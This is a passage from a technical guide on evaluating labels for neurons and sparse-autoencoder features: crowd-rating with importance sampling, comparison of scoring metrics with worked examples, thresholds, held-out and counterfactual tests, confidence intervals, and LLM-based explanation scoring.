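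An engineer can reduce the problem by also labelling the control photographs, at least those with high activations. Generating near misses also helps. For the "ruler" unit, these might show a measuring tape, a coin or a pen line beside the lesion. If they activate the unit as strongly as rulers do, the label is too narrow. The engineer should also look at the generated images before trusting a low score, since an image generator may be bad at drawing a ruler as seen through a dermatologist's lens.

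### Getting more from fewer ratings

*Beyond Top Activations* combines human and model labels to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and a concept across a whole dataset. The correlation is an average over all $N$ inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar{a}_i \bar{c}_i,$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ are the activation and the concept label on input $i$ after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the concept is present in 1% of inputs, $\bar{c}_i$ is about 9.9 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent. Each input with the concept therefore carries about 99 times the weight of an input without it, for the same activation. A random sample of 180 inputs contains 1.8 such inputs on average, and has a 16% chance of containing none.

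The researchers' solution is model-guided importance sampling, which shows raters the informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so:

1. Run the network on every input to get the activations, and run SigLIP to get a rough guess at each concept label.
2. Give each input a sampling probability proportional to the size of $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$, using SigLIP's guess for the label.
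3. Mix these probabilities with uniform ones, in the ratio 80 to 20, to get the final probability $q_i$.
4. Draw inputs with these probabilities and have people label them.
5. Average $\bar{a}_i\bar{c}_i$ over the sample with the human labels, multiplying each term by $1/(Nq_i)$.

An input that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling therefore counts one twentieth as much. Because part of the sampling is uniform, inputs that SigLIP missed can still be drawn, and no weight can exceed 5. The method needed about one thirteenth as many inputs as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. With 180 inputs, guided sampling cut the average error in the correlation from 68% to 9% for concepts SigLIP detected almost perfectly, but made almost no difference for those it detected little better than chance.

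To deal with noisy ratings, the researchers replace the majority vote with Bayes' rule. They start from a prior probability that the concept is present and update it with each rating, assuming every rater is wrong 23% of the time. A "yes" multiplies the odds by $0.77/0.23 \approx 3.3$ and a "no" divides them by the same number. The prior can be a fixed 0.05 or SigLIP's own estimate for that image. With three raters, the resulting label is:

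| "Yes" ratings | Majority vote | Prior of 0.05 | SigLIP estimate of 0.6 | SigLIP estimate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |

This cut the number of ratings needed per input to about a third. The last column shows the risk of using SigLIP's estimate. If SigLIP is confidently wrong, ratings from three people who all see the ruler barely change the label.

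The paper puts the combined cost reduction at about 40 times, from roughly $90,000 to $2,160. The study paid $2,160 for 540,000 ratings at $0.004 each, covering 1,000 pairs of a neuron and an explanation, with 180 inputs per pair and three ratings per input. The $90,000 is an estimate of what uniform sampling with majority voting would have cost for the same accuracy. The size of the saving is uncertain because the first version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a drop from $108,000 to $720, with a rater error of 13%. That version validated the method on five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", while the later version used ten neurons and found more error.

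At $2.16 per pair, the estimated correlation was off by about 20% on average, or 25% without SigLIP's estimates as the prior. That is accurate enough to compare methods over 100 neurons. An engineer judging a single unit can afford more ratings, since nine on each of 600 inputs would cost $21.60 at the same rate.

The study compared five explanation methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations scored highest on both networks. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, but was limited to one concept in this comparison. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write descriptions, did no better than simpler methods. The researchers think this is because the two methods focus on the highest activations and produce labels that are too specific. Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2, so engineers should check labels from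 any of these methods before accepting them.

Linear Explanations, the winning method, came from two of the same researchers. It used SigLIP to choose its labels, and SigLIP also supplied the prior for the ratings used to evaluate those labels. When the researchers used the fixed prior instead, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect, an older method from the same group, was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that Linear Explanations beats the language-model methods is stronger.

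### Image, pixel or token

Labels can apply to a whole image or to individual pixels. Whole-image labels take less work to make, but the engineer can't use them to tell whether the unit responds to the ruler or to the shaved skin around it. Pixel labels let the engineer check whether the high activations lie on the ruler.

With whole-image labels, the engineer also has to reduce a channel's grid of activations to one number, and the choice of method affects which concepts seem to fit. Kopf and colleagues take the average. On a 7 × 7 grid, if a small ruler produces an activation of 10 in one cell and 0 elsewhere, the average is about 0.2, while a faint activation of 0.5 in every cell has an average of 0.5. Taking the maximum reverses the order, giving 10 and 0.5. The maximum suits small objects better but is more sensitive to a single stray cell. It is best to use the number that the network's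 decision depends on. If the next layer receives the average, as is common at the end of an image network, that number is the average.

Text can be labelled by passage or by token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes. Bolukbasi and colleagues used one activation per sentence, so their data cannot show which word caused it. Token labels can, but the comparison needs to allow for small differences in position. Many language models process text from left to right, so a unit that detects negation may activate on the word after "not", which a strict comparison would count as a miss. Token labels also make most concepts much rarer, since a word that appears in 10% of 50-token passages may make up only 0.2% of the tokens. This is one reason tests of language-model features often mix top-activating texts with random ones instead of using a purely random sample.

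### Keeping the test data separate

An explanation will usually look better on the data that produced it than on new data. Network Dissection, for example, labels each unit with one of 1,197 Broden concepts. If each wrong concept has a 1% chance of appearing to fit a unit by accident, about 12 of them will, and the unit may get one of those as its label. That label would appear to fit again if it were tested on the same images. Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided this by splitting each collection at random, using 60% of the images to produce explanations, 20% to tune the settings and 20% to report results.

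Oikarinen and colleagues scored explanations on the same ImageNet validation images used to produce them, except where a method required its own dataset. With 50,000 images, the advantage from this reuse is probably small for common concepts, but it could matter for rare ones. It may also favour methods that used ImageNet over those that required Broden.

A random split can put near-copies in different parts. The hospital may have several photographs of the same mole, with the same ruler in each, so the engineer should put all of a patient's photographs in the same part. Similarly, all passages from one text document should go in the same part.

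The misjudged photographs that first made the engineer suspect the rulers also belong with the data that produced the explanation. They can't confirm the suspicion, because the engineer formed it by looking at them. To confirm it, the engineer needs to collect new false alarms, and should set some aside, unexamined, for testing the repaired model.

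## Scoring how well a concept matches a unit's activations

Once the photographs are labelled, the engineer can check the label "ruler" by comparing two lists of numbers. One list, $a$, holds the unit's activation on each of the $n$ inputs. The other, $c$, holds the concept labels, which are 1 where the concept is present, 0 where it is absent, and a fraction where raters disagreed. Oikarinen and colleagues found that 19 published evaluation methods fit this pattern, although some look very different. For example, asking people whether a label suits the most activating images amounts to filling in $c$ for those images only.

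The methods also differ in the formula that turns the two lists into a score. This choice matters a lot because several popular formulas give an almost perfect score to a badly wrong label.

### The formulas

Many of the formulas need yes-or-no values. The usual approach is to call the unit active on some top fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs, such as the top 0.5%, and to call the concept present where its label is at least 0.5. Every input then falls into one of four groups:

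| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Unit inactive | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

These names treat the concept as a prediction of the unit's activity, which is the direction Oikarinen and colleagues use. As before, recall is the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and precision the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit:

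$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

Many other papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two names. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which direction each paper uses.

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the unit is active and the concept present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds:

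$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, the two always rank labels in the same order. Accuracy counts every input where the unit and the concept agree, and balanced accuracy averages the agreement on active and inactive inputs:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{n}, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right).$$

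The AUC compares every active input with every inactive one. If $A$ is the set of active inputs and $I$ the set of inactive ones, it is the share of pairs in which the active input has the higher concept label, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A||I|}\sum_{j \in A}\sum_{i \in I}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i < c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\right).$$

With generated pictures, Kopf and colleagues use an AUC that splits the inputs by concept and compares the two groups' activations. Oikarinen and colleagues call this inverse AUC because it swaps the roles of concept and activation.

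The AUPRC, or area under the precision-recall curve, suits concept labels that are fractions. The engineer lowers the cut-off for "concept present" one step at a time, records recall $R_k$ and precision $P_k$ at each step, and computes

$$\text{AUPRC} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})P_k.$$

The remaining formulas use the activations themselves, without a threshold. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it. It has no fixed scale, so doubling all of a unit's activations doubles its MAD. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity are

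$$\text{correlation} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\sigma_c}, \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}},$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. Correlation equals the cosine after subtracting the mean from each list.

### One unit and three labels

Suppose a scene classifier has a unit that detects pedestrian crossings. In a set of 10,000 photographs, its activation is 1 on the 100 that show a crossing and 0 on the rest. An automatic tool labels the unit "street scene", a concept present in 1,000 of the photographs, including all 100 with a crossing.

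The counts are $TP = 100$, $FN = 0$, $FP = 900$ and $TN = 9{,}000$. Recall is $100/100 = 1$, because every photograph that activates the unit does show a street. Accuracy is $9{,}100/10{,}000 = 0.91$, and balanced accuracy is $(1 + 9{,}000/9{,}900)/2 = 0.95$. But precision is only $100/1{,}000 = 0.10$, because nine out of ten street scenes leave the unit inactive. IoU is also $100/1{,}000 = 0.10$, and F1 is $200/1{,}100 = 0.18$. With yes-or-no values on both sides, the correlation simplifies to

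$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{100 \times 9{,}000}{\sqrt{1{,}000 \times 100 \times 9{,}900 \times 9{,}000}} = 0.30.$$

Suppose the tool had chosen "pedestrian crossing at night", which appears in 10 of the 100 photographs with a crossing and nowhere else. The counts become $TP = 10$, $FN = 90$, $FP = 0$ and $TN = 9{,}900$.

| Metric | "Pedestrian crossing" (correct) | "Street scene" (too broad) | "Pedestrian crossing at night" (too narrow) |
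|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy, AUC | 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| MAD | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUPRC | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both wrong labels score low on the measures in the last five rows. On every other measure, at least one of them scores 0.91 or more. Accuracy is the least useful measure, because even a label for something that never appears, such as "giraffe", would score 0.99 by matching the unit on the 9,900 photographs where the unit is inactive.

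### Which metrics fall when the label gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this comparison into two tests that don't require knowing what the concepts mean. Both start with a unit and its best available label, then corrupt the concept labels.

- The Missing Labels Test changes each positive concept label to 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The Extra Labels Test marks random inputs as containing the concept until it is about twice as common. This imitates a label that is too broad.

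A sound metric should fall in both cases. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it exceeded 0.001. They ran the tests on real units in eight settings, which included image and language models, output and hidden neurons, concept bottleneck models and linear probes. They also simulated ideal units that match their concept perfectly, with frequencies from about one input in two to one in 10,000. A metric passes if, on average, it falls more than 90% of the time in both tests, on both real and ideal units.

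Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine and AUPRC. The table gives the results on real units for these five and some of the others. The last column comes from a separate experiment on units with known meanings.

| Metric | Missing Labels: score fell | Extra Labels: score fell | Score on known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
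| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |

Random damage only roughly imitates a wrong label, so the researchers repeated the tests on one image model with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy. The same five metrics still scored above 90%, and the metrics that had failed with random damage failed again.

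#### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Most of the failing metrics work well enough when the concept is common. Let an ideal unit be active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, and double its concept labels at random. As fractions of all inputs, the counts are now $TP = \gamma$, $FP = \gamma$, $FN = 0$ and $TN = 1 - 2\gamma$. The scores, which were all 1 before the damage, fall by these amounts:

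$$\text{accuracy: } \gamma, \qquad \text{balanced accuracy: } \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad F_1\text{: } \frac{1}{3}, \qquad \text{IoU: } \frac{1}{2}.$$

For a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on one input in 10,000, mistakes in matching the concept lower accuracy by only 0.0001. Almost all inputs are true negatives, where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent, and accuracy counts these as correct. F1 and IoU leave them out, so they fall by the same amount however rare the concept is.

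The real units show the same effect. On bird photographs, where every concept appeared in at least 5% of images, accuracy fell for 87% of a concept bottleneck model's units in the Missing Labels Test. On ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of images, accuracy never fell by more than 0.001. An engineer who tests a metric only on common concepts may therefore miss that it fails on rare ones.

Sampling can also make a good metric unreliable. To reduce labelling, many evaluations use a mixture of top-activating and random inputs. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, correlation failed the Extra Labels Test. In the street example, such a sample would contain 25 photographs of crossings and only two or three other street scenes, so the correlation for "street scene" would rise from 0.30 to about 0.9. Weighting each input according to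 how likely it was to be sampled, as in the importance sampling described earlier, corrects for this.

#### Units with known meanings

The units with known meanings were mostly output neurons and the concept neurons of bottleneck models. Oikarinen and colleagues used each metric to score every pairing of these units with candidate concepts, then checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They measured this with AUPRC over the pairs, where 1 means that every correct pair outscored every wrong one and random guessing gives almost 0. Averaged over ten setups, correlation did best at 0.877, followed by cosine at 0.867 and AUPRC, which was also one of the metrics tested, at 0.841.

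The gaps between metrics depend heavily on the candidate labels. When the candidates were the 1,000 ImageNet classes, none of which contains another, recall scored 0.999. After the researchers added 400 broader categories and matching units, recall dropped to 0.083, while correlation stayed at 0.940. The second result is more relevant to debugging because candidate labels often mix broad and narrow terms, such as "ruler", "measuring device" and "object beside the lesion". The researchers caution that hidden units may behave differently from these output and concept units.

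#### What passing does not guarantee

Cosine passed both tests and came second on known units, but its results can change sharply when every activation of a unit goes up by the same constant. This is a serious flaw because the next layer can cancel the increase by adjusting its offsets, so the unit's meaning stays the same. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of a bottleneck model's concept neurons, cosine's score on known units fell from 0.90 to 0.04 according to their table, or from 0.99 to 0.01 according to their text, while the other metrics' scores stayed the same.

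In the street example, adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine for "pedestrian crossing" from 1 to 0.20, while "street scene" gets 0.34. The label "photograph", which is true of all 10,000 images, gets 0.995. Correlation subtracts the means first, so adding a constant doesn't change it.

F1 and IoU also did worse on the Missing Labels Test in one setting, the output layer of a network trained to recognize places. Their scores dropped for only 57% of units there, compared with averages above 90% across all eight settings. The threshold may be the reason. If it marks far fewer inputs as active than contain the concept, F1 is close to twice the precision, which doesn't change when concept labels go missing at random.

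The researchers describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient, so a metric that passes both can still be unreliable in some situations. Failing either test is a good reason not to rely on a metric alone. Correlation is the best default on this evidence, and reporting recall and precision alongside it shows in what way a label is wrong.

### Setting the threshold

Recall, precision, F1 and IoU all depend on the threshold above which the engineer counts a unit as active. Suppose the crossing unit activates with varying strength on its 100 photographs and faintly on a few others. If the threshold marks the top 50 photographs as active, the correct label has a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. If it marks the top 200, the label has a recall of 0.5 and the same F1. The correct label loses a third of its F1 in both cases because the number of photographs marked active doesn't match the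 number that contain the concept.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) shows how much the activation threshold matters for real neurons. For each labelled concept, it measures the share of images of other things that activate the associated neurons. For "building", the share among images from a Google search was 43.4% when any activation above zero counted, 12.3% at a threshold of 20%, 2.3% at 40% and 0.2% at 60%. For "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a large road, the share fell from 85.0% to 2.9%. The source of the images mattered too, since only 11.5% of the non-building images from ADE20K activated the "building" neurons at all.

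A high threshold makes almost any unit look selective, but it also discards many photographs that contain the concept. It may also discard activations that matter to the model, since Oikarinen and Weng found that a neuron's highest activation range accounts for little of its causal effect. It makes sense to choose the threshold on a separate set of inputs and report the score at several values around it. If "ruler" beats the other candidates at only one threshold, the result is fragile. For sparse-autoencoder features, zero is a natural starting point because most activations are exactly zero.

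Correlation avoids the choice, but a yes-or-no concept cannot account for differences in how strongly the unit activates, so even the correct label can score below 1. If the crossing unit's activations were spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the 100 photographs with a crossing, and were zero elsewhere, the correct label would score about 0.86.

### Testing a proposed label on fresh images

Some methods test a label on new images collected for the purpose. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis*, used a technique called concept induction, which searches a hierarchy of terms for one that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. Their hierarchy has about 2 million classes and comes from Wikipedia. They applied the technique to the 64 neurons in one layer of a network that classifies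 scenes. Akkamahadevi, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Evaluation of Concept Induction in Explainable AI Using Multiple Datasets*, automated the procedure and repeated it on five sets of scenes:

1. For each neuron, collect the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum as positive examples, and those at 20% or less as negative ones.
2. Look up the objects that people have marked in these images, and have a reasoning program propose labels that separate the two sets.
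3. Search the web for each proposed label and download 100 images.
4. Run 80% of these images through the network. Keep the label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron.
5. On the remaining 20%, use a Mann-Whitney test to compare the neuron's activations on images of its label with those on images found for other neurons' labels. Accept the label if the difference is significant at the 5% level.

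Using new images is a strength, because a label that fitted the original photographs by accident will usually fail on new ones. The scores are weaker, because Step 2 ranks labels by coverage, which is the share of positive and negative examples that the label classifies correctly. Coverage is accuracy with the middling activations left out, so like accuracy it can be misleadingly high for rare concepts. If a neuron had 20 positive and 980 negative examples, a label that fitted no images would have a coverage of 98%.

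Step 4 measures precision, so it does not detect labels that are too narrow. It also accepts any neuron that is active on nearly all images. The Mann-Whitney test in step 5 rejects some of these cases. For example, it rejected neuron 13, labelled "counter and bulletin board", which was active on 97.5% of its target images and 96.9% of the others.

But the Mann-Whitney statistic, divided by the number of pairs, is the inverse AUC, which failed the Missing Labels Test. Also, a significant result shows only that the two groups differ, and with enough images even a tiny difference is significant. With 200 target images and 1,000 others, an inverse AUC of 0.55 is significant, although chance is 0.5. In the earlier paper *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), neuron 1 passed with a p-value below 0.00001, although some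 target images did not activate it and some of the others did.

Neuron 37 shows what this can mean in practice. Akkamahadevi and colleagues confirmed its label, "hill", because 90% of hill images activated it and the test gave a p-value of about 0.00005. In the same test, 40% of the other images activated it too. If hills appeared in 5% of the photographs the network sees in use, recall would be

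$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.90}{0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.40} \approx 0.11,$$

so about nine in ten activating photographs would contain no hill. F1 would be 0.19, close to the score of "street scene" in the invented example. A higher activation threshold might improve this, but the acceptance rule doesn't require one.

The original study confirmed 19 labels, and the five new runs confirmed 15, 17, 15, 19 and 7. The procedure seems to repeat fairly well, though the rule's weaknesses also affect these counts. Neuron 22's label also changed from "skyscraper" to "bus" when the researchers retrained the network on the same scenes. This is weak evidence against the method, because retraining need not put the same detector in position 22.

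An engineer could keep the fresh images and also measure recall by labelling whether the concept is present in ordinary photographs that activate the unit. This takes little work because only those photographs need labels. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly suggest combining precision from generated images with recall from human raters into an F1 score.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A label can score well on every metric because the concept always appears alongside something else. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues therefore added a second check in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and matched the features to concepts that people had marked in two collections, one with 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and one with 80 everyday objects.

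The simplest match pairs each concept with the feature that has the highest F1. But autoencoders often split a concept across several features. If one feature is active on 60 of 100 images with a striped belly and another on the remaining 40, their F1 scores are 0.75 and 0.57, although together they match the concept perfectly. Klotz and colleagues build such groups step by step:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the images with the concept, favouring features that are rarely active on other images.
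2. Set aside the images with the concept that this feature covers.
3. Pick the feature that best matches the images still uncovered, and count the group as active whenever any of its features is.
4. Stop when another feature no longer raises the group's F1, or when the group reaches a size limit, normally three.

These groups consistently scored higher than single features. For debugging, a group also identifies other units that an engineer might have to suppress along with the first.

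The second check uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute. An image editor changed, for example, a bird's breast from plain to spotted, or removed an umbrella from a street. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in activity, counted as 0 or 1, of the features matched to the attribute that the editor added. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the attribute it removed. If the features respond correctly, the first is positive and the second negative. The test examines the input claim more strictly than a comparison on ordinary photographs, but it doesn't look at the effect on the model's output.

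Klotz and colleagues conclude that the two checks largely agree, but not always. On birds, autoencoders whose features matched the human labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. One common type, trained on CLIP's representations, was an exception. Its match improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday photographs the link was weaker, because the match kept improving in larger autoencoders while the response to edits declined. A better match from the grouping method did not predict a better response on these photographs, and for single features a better match went with a worse response.

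One feature matched to "sports ball" shows how a match can mislead. Its four most activating images were all about tennis, but one had no visible ball, so the feature may detect tennis in general. Editing out the ball while keeping the court and the player would help settle this, because a ball detector should stop activating.

Some of the edits are faulty. When the researchers re-examined bird edits that had passed their automatic filter, they rejected 10.7%. They also measured how often features matched to unedited attributes changed anyway, and found an average of 0.12 for everyday photographs and 0.21 for birds. They consider these rates low, but the rate for birds, about one in five, seems high enough for an engineer to want a control. The hospital's engineer could pair each photograph from which she removes a ruler with one from which she removes an unrelated patch of skin, and compare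 how much the unit's activation changes.

### How certain the score is

The size of the probing dataset can give a false sense of certainty. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 photographs contain a ruler and the unit is active on 9 of them. Precision is 0.9, but it rests on 10 photographs. A standard 95% interval for a share $\hat{p}$ out of $m$ cases is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

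which here runs from 0.60 to 0.98. The same formula works for recall, with $m$ as the number of photographs that activate the unit.

F1, AUPRC and correlation have no equally simple interval formula that is accurate for rare concepts. The bootstrap works for all of them if the data contain enough examples of the concept. The engineer draws $n$ photographs from the dataset at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Photographs of the same patient are not independent, so she should draw patients instead of single photographs. To compare two labels, she should calculate both scores on each draw and use the spread of their difference, which is often much narrower than one would expect from the two separate intervals.

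#### Allowing for a search

A search through many labels, as with the 1,197 Broden concepts earlier, will turn up some that fit by chance, so the best-scoring label seems to fit better than it does.

Shuffling shows how well the best label would score by chance. The engineer randomly reassigns the unit's activations to different photographs, searches all the candidate labels again and records the best score. She repeats this a thousand times. A label found on the real data has to beat the level that only 5% of these best scores exceed. This method works for any metric and accounts for overlap between candidate labels. If she also searches many units for a ruler detector, she has to repeat that search for each shuffle, keeping all the units' activations for each photograph together.

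Klotz and colleagues found that an autoencoder with random weights matched the human labels increasingly well as it grew from 128 to 4,096 features, simply because there were more features to choose from. They subtract its score from the trained autoencoder's. This baseline is stricter than shuffling, since random features still respond to real patterns in the images. The baseline is also useful for ordinary neurons, because random directions in BERT looked about as meaningful as its neurons did.

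The engineer needs neither correction when they pick one label using one set of photographs and score only that label on another set. This is usually the simplest solution if enough photographs contain the concept.

### Reading a low score

No single cutoff score separates good labels from bad ones, but shuffling gives a lower reference point, and a classifier trained on the concept labels can give an upper one. All the autoencoders that Klotz and colleagues tested scored well below such classifiers on birds, so even the best available feature may match a concept only partly.

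Some low scores come from annotation mistakes, so the engineer should look at the photographs where the unit and the annotations disagree before deciding that the concept is a poor match. For "striped breast", Klotz and colleagues found images that activated the unit and clearly showed stripes the annotators had not marked. If the annotations are sound, the engineer can use recall and precision to narrow down the cause.

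| Recall | Precision | Likely cause | What to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The label is too broad, or the concept is split across units | Photographs with the concept that leave the unit inactive |
| Low | High | The label is too narrow, or names one of several meanings | Activating photographs without the concept |
| Low | Low | The label is wrong, or overlaps only partly with the right one | Both |

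When the label is too broad, the photographs that match it but leave the unit inactive often fail to meet an extra condition for activating it. For example, a unit labelled "bird" might be active only on birds in flight. If these photographs show no such pattern, other units may respond to them, and the engineer can use the grouping method to look for those units.

When recall is low, it helps to check whether the activating photographs without the concept share anything with those that contain it. Klotz and colleagues matched a group of features to "orange upperparts", but three of the group's four most activating images showed birds that were orange underneath, so "orange plumage" would probably fit better.

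Sometimes no broader label is sensible. Suppose a unit is active on 60 photographs of pedestrian crossings and 40 of piano keyboards. "Pedestrian crossing" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. The broader label "striped object" has perfect recall, but if 500 photographs show something striped, its F1 is only 0.33. "Pedestrian crossing or piano keyboard" scores 1 on both recall and precision. Oikarinen and colleagues treat a unit with several meanings as an "or" of concepts, so they count a label that names just one of them as too narrow.

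The engineer can find such combinations by adding one concept at a time and keeping it only if F1 rises on photographs she didn't use to choose it. Adding a concept can't lower recall, so higher recall alone doesn't show that the concept belongs in the label. If the "ruler" unit detects both rulers and the straight edges of some lesions, "ruler" is a correct but partial label, and suppressing the unit would remove information about both.

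## Scoring explanations of language-model features with another language model

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually have one language model write a label for each feature and another test it. This is practical for thousands of features, but the scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, and some test sets reveal the right answers.

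Suppose the hospital also uses a language model to sort patient messages, and the model marks too many of them as urgent. The engineer finds an SAE feature that is active on many of the misjudged messages. An automatic tool has labelled the feature "medication doses" and given the label a high score. She has to decide how much to trust that score.

### How the pipeline works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the basic procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and other researchers have since applied it to SAE features:

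1. Run the model under study on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Pick some texts that activate the feature, mark the active tokens, and show the texts to a language model (the explainer), which writes a short label.
3. Pick other texts, including some that don't activate the feature, and give them to a second language model (the scorer) together with the label.
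4. Have the scorer predict the activations, and compare its predictions with the recorded ones.

This scoring method tests only whether a label describes the inputs that activate a unit. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a label can score well and still fail to describe the unit's causal role in the model.

In the original version of step 4, called simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which suits features that are rarely active. But Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that simulation takes a lot of computation and needs a fairly large scorer to give meaningful results. In earlier work, Paulo and other colleagues had therefore added two simpler tests. In detection, the scorer judges whether a text activates the feature anywhere. In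 fuzzing, some tokens in the text are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. For the label "medication doses", "20 mg" might be marked in one text and "next Tuesday" in another.

Puri and colleagues designed the FADE framework in 2025 to distinguish different kinds of failure. One of its measures, purity, shows whether high activations are exclusive to the concept. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates ordinary texts 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit the label. The score is the average precision when the texts are ranked from highest to lowest activation, so it is high if the texts that fit the label come first.

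| Test | What the scorer predicts or rates | Score | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The activation of every token | Correlation | 0 |
| Detection | Whether a text activates the feature | AUC or balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens fit the label | AUC or balanced accuracy | 0.5 |
| Purity | How well each text fits the label | Average precision | Roughly the share of texts that fit |

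Plain accuracy would be misleading for detection and fuzzing. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their labels and scores, stores fuzzing tests with 20 activating texts and five others per feature. A scorer that always answers "yes" is right on 80% of these texts, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

### Mixing top-activating and random texts

Most features are rarely active, so the test texts usually come from top-and-random sampling, which mixes top-activating inputs with random ones. This sampling makes two kinds of poor label look good.

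The first is a label that is too broad. Suppose the feature detects medication doses, but its label is "health". Every activating text fits the label, and so do perhaps 3% of random web texts. Balanced accuracy in a detection test is then $(1 + 0.97)/2 = 0.985$. If the engineer instead draws the random texts from patients' messages, and 90% of those without a dose are about health, the same label scores $(1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55$. Texts from the model's work therefore test the label much more strictly.

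The second is a label that identifies the right texts but the wrong tokens. Simulation pools all the tokens from all the texts into one correlation, so a scorer can raise its score by predicting higher activations throughout the top texts. For example, suppose there are ten top texts and ten random ones, each ten tokens long. One token in each top text has an activation of 10, and all other activations are zero. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token in the top texts and 0 for every token in the random ones gets a correlation of 0.23, although its predictions don't distinguish the active token from the others in the same text.

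Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a formula that separates the two skills:

$$r = W\sqrt{(1-S)(1-\hat S)} + B\sqrt{S\hat S}.$$

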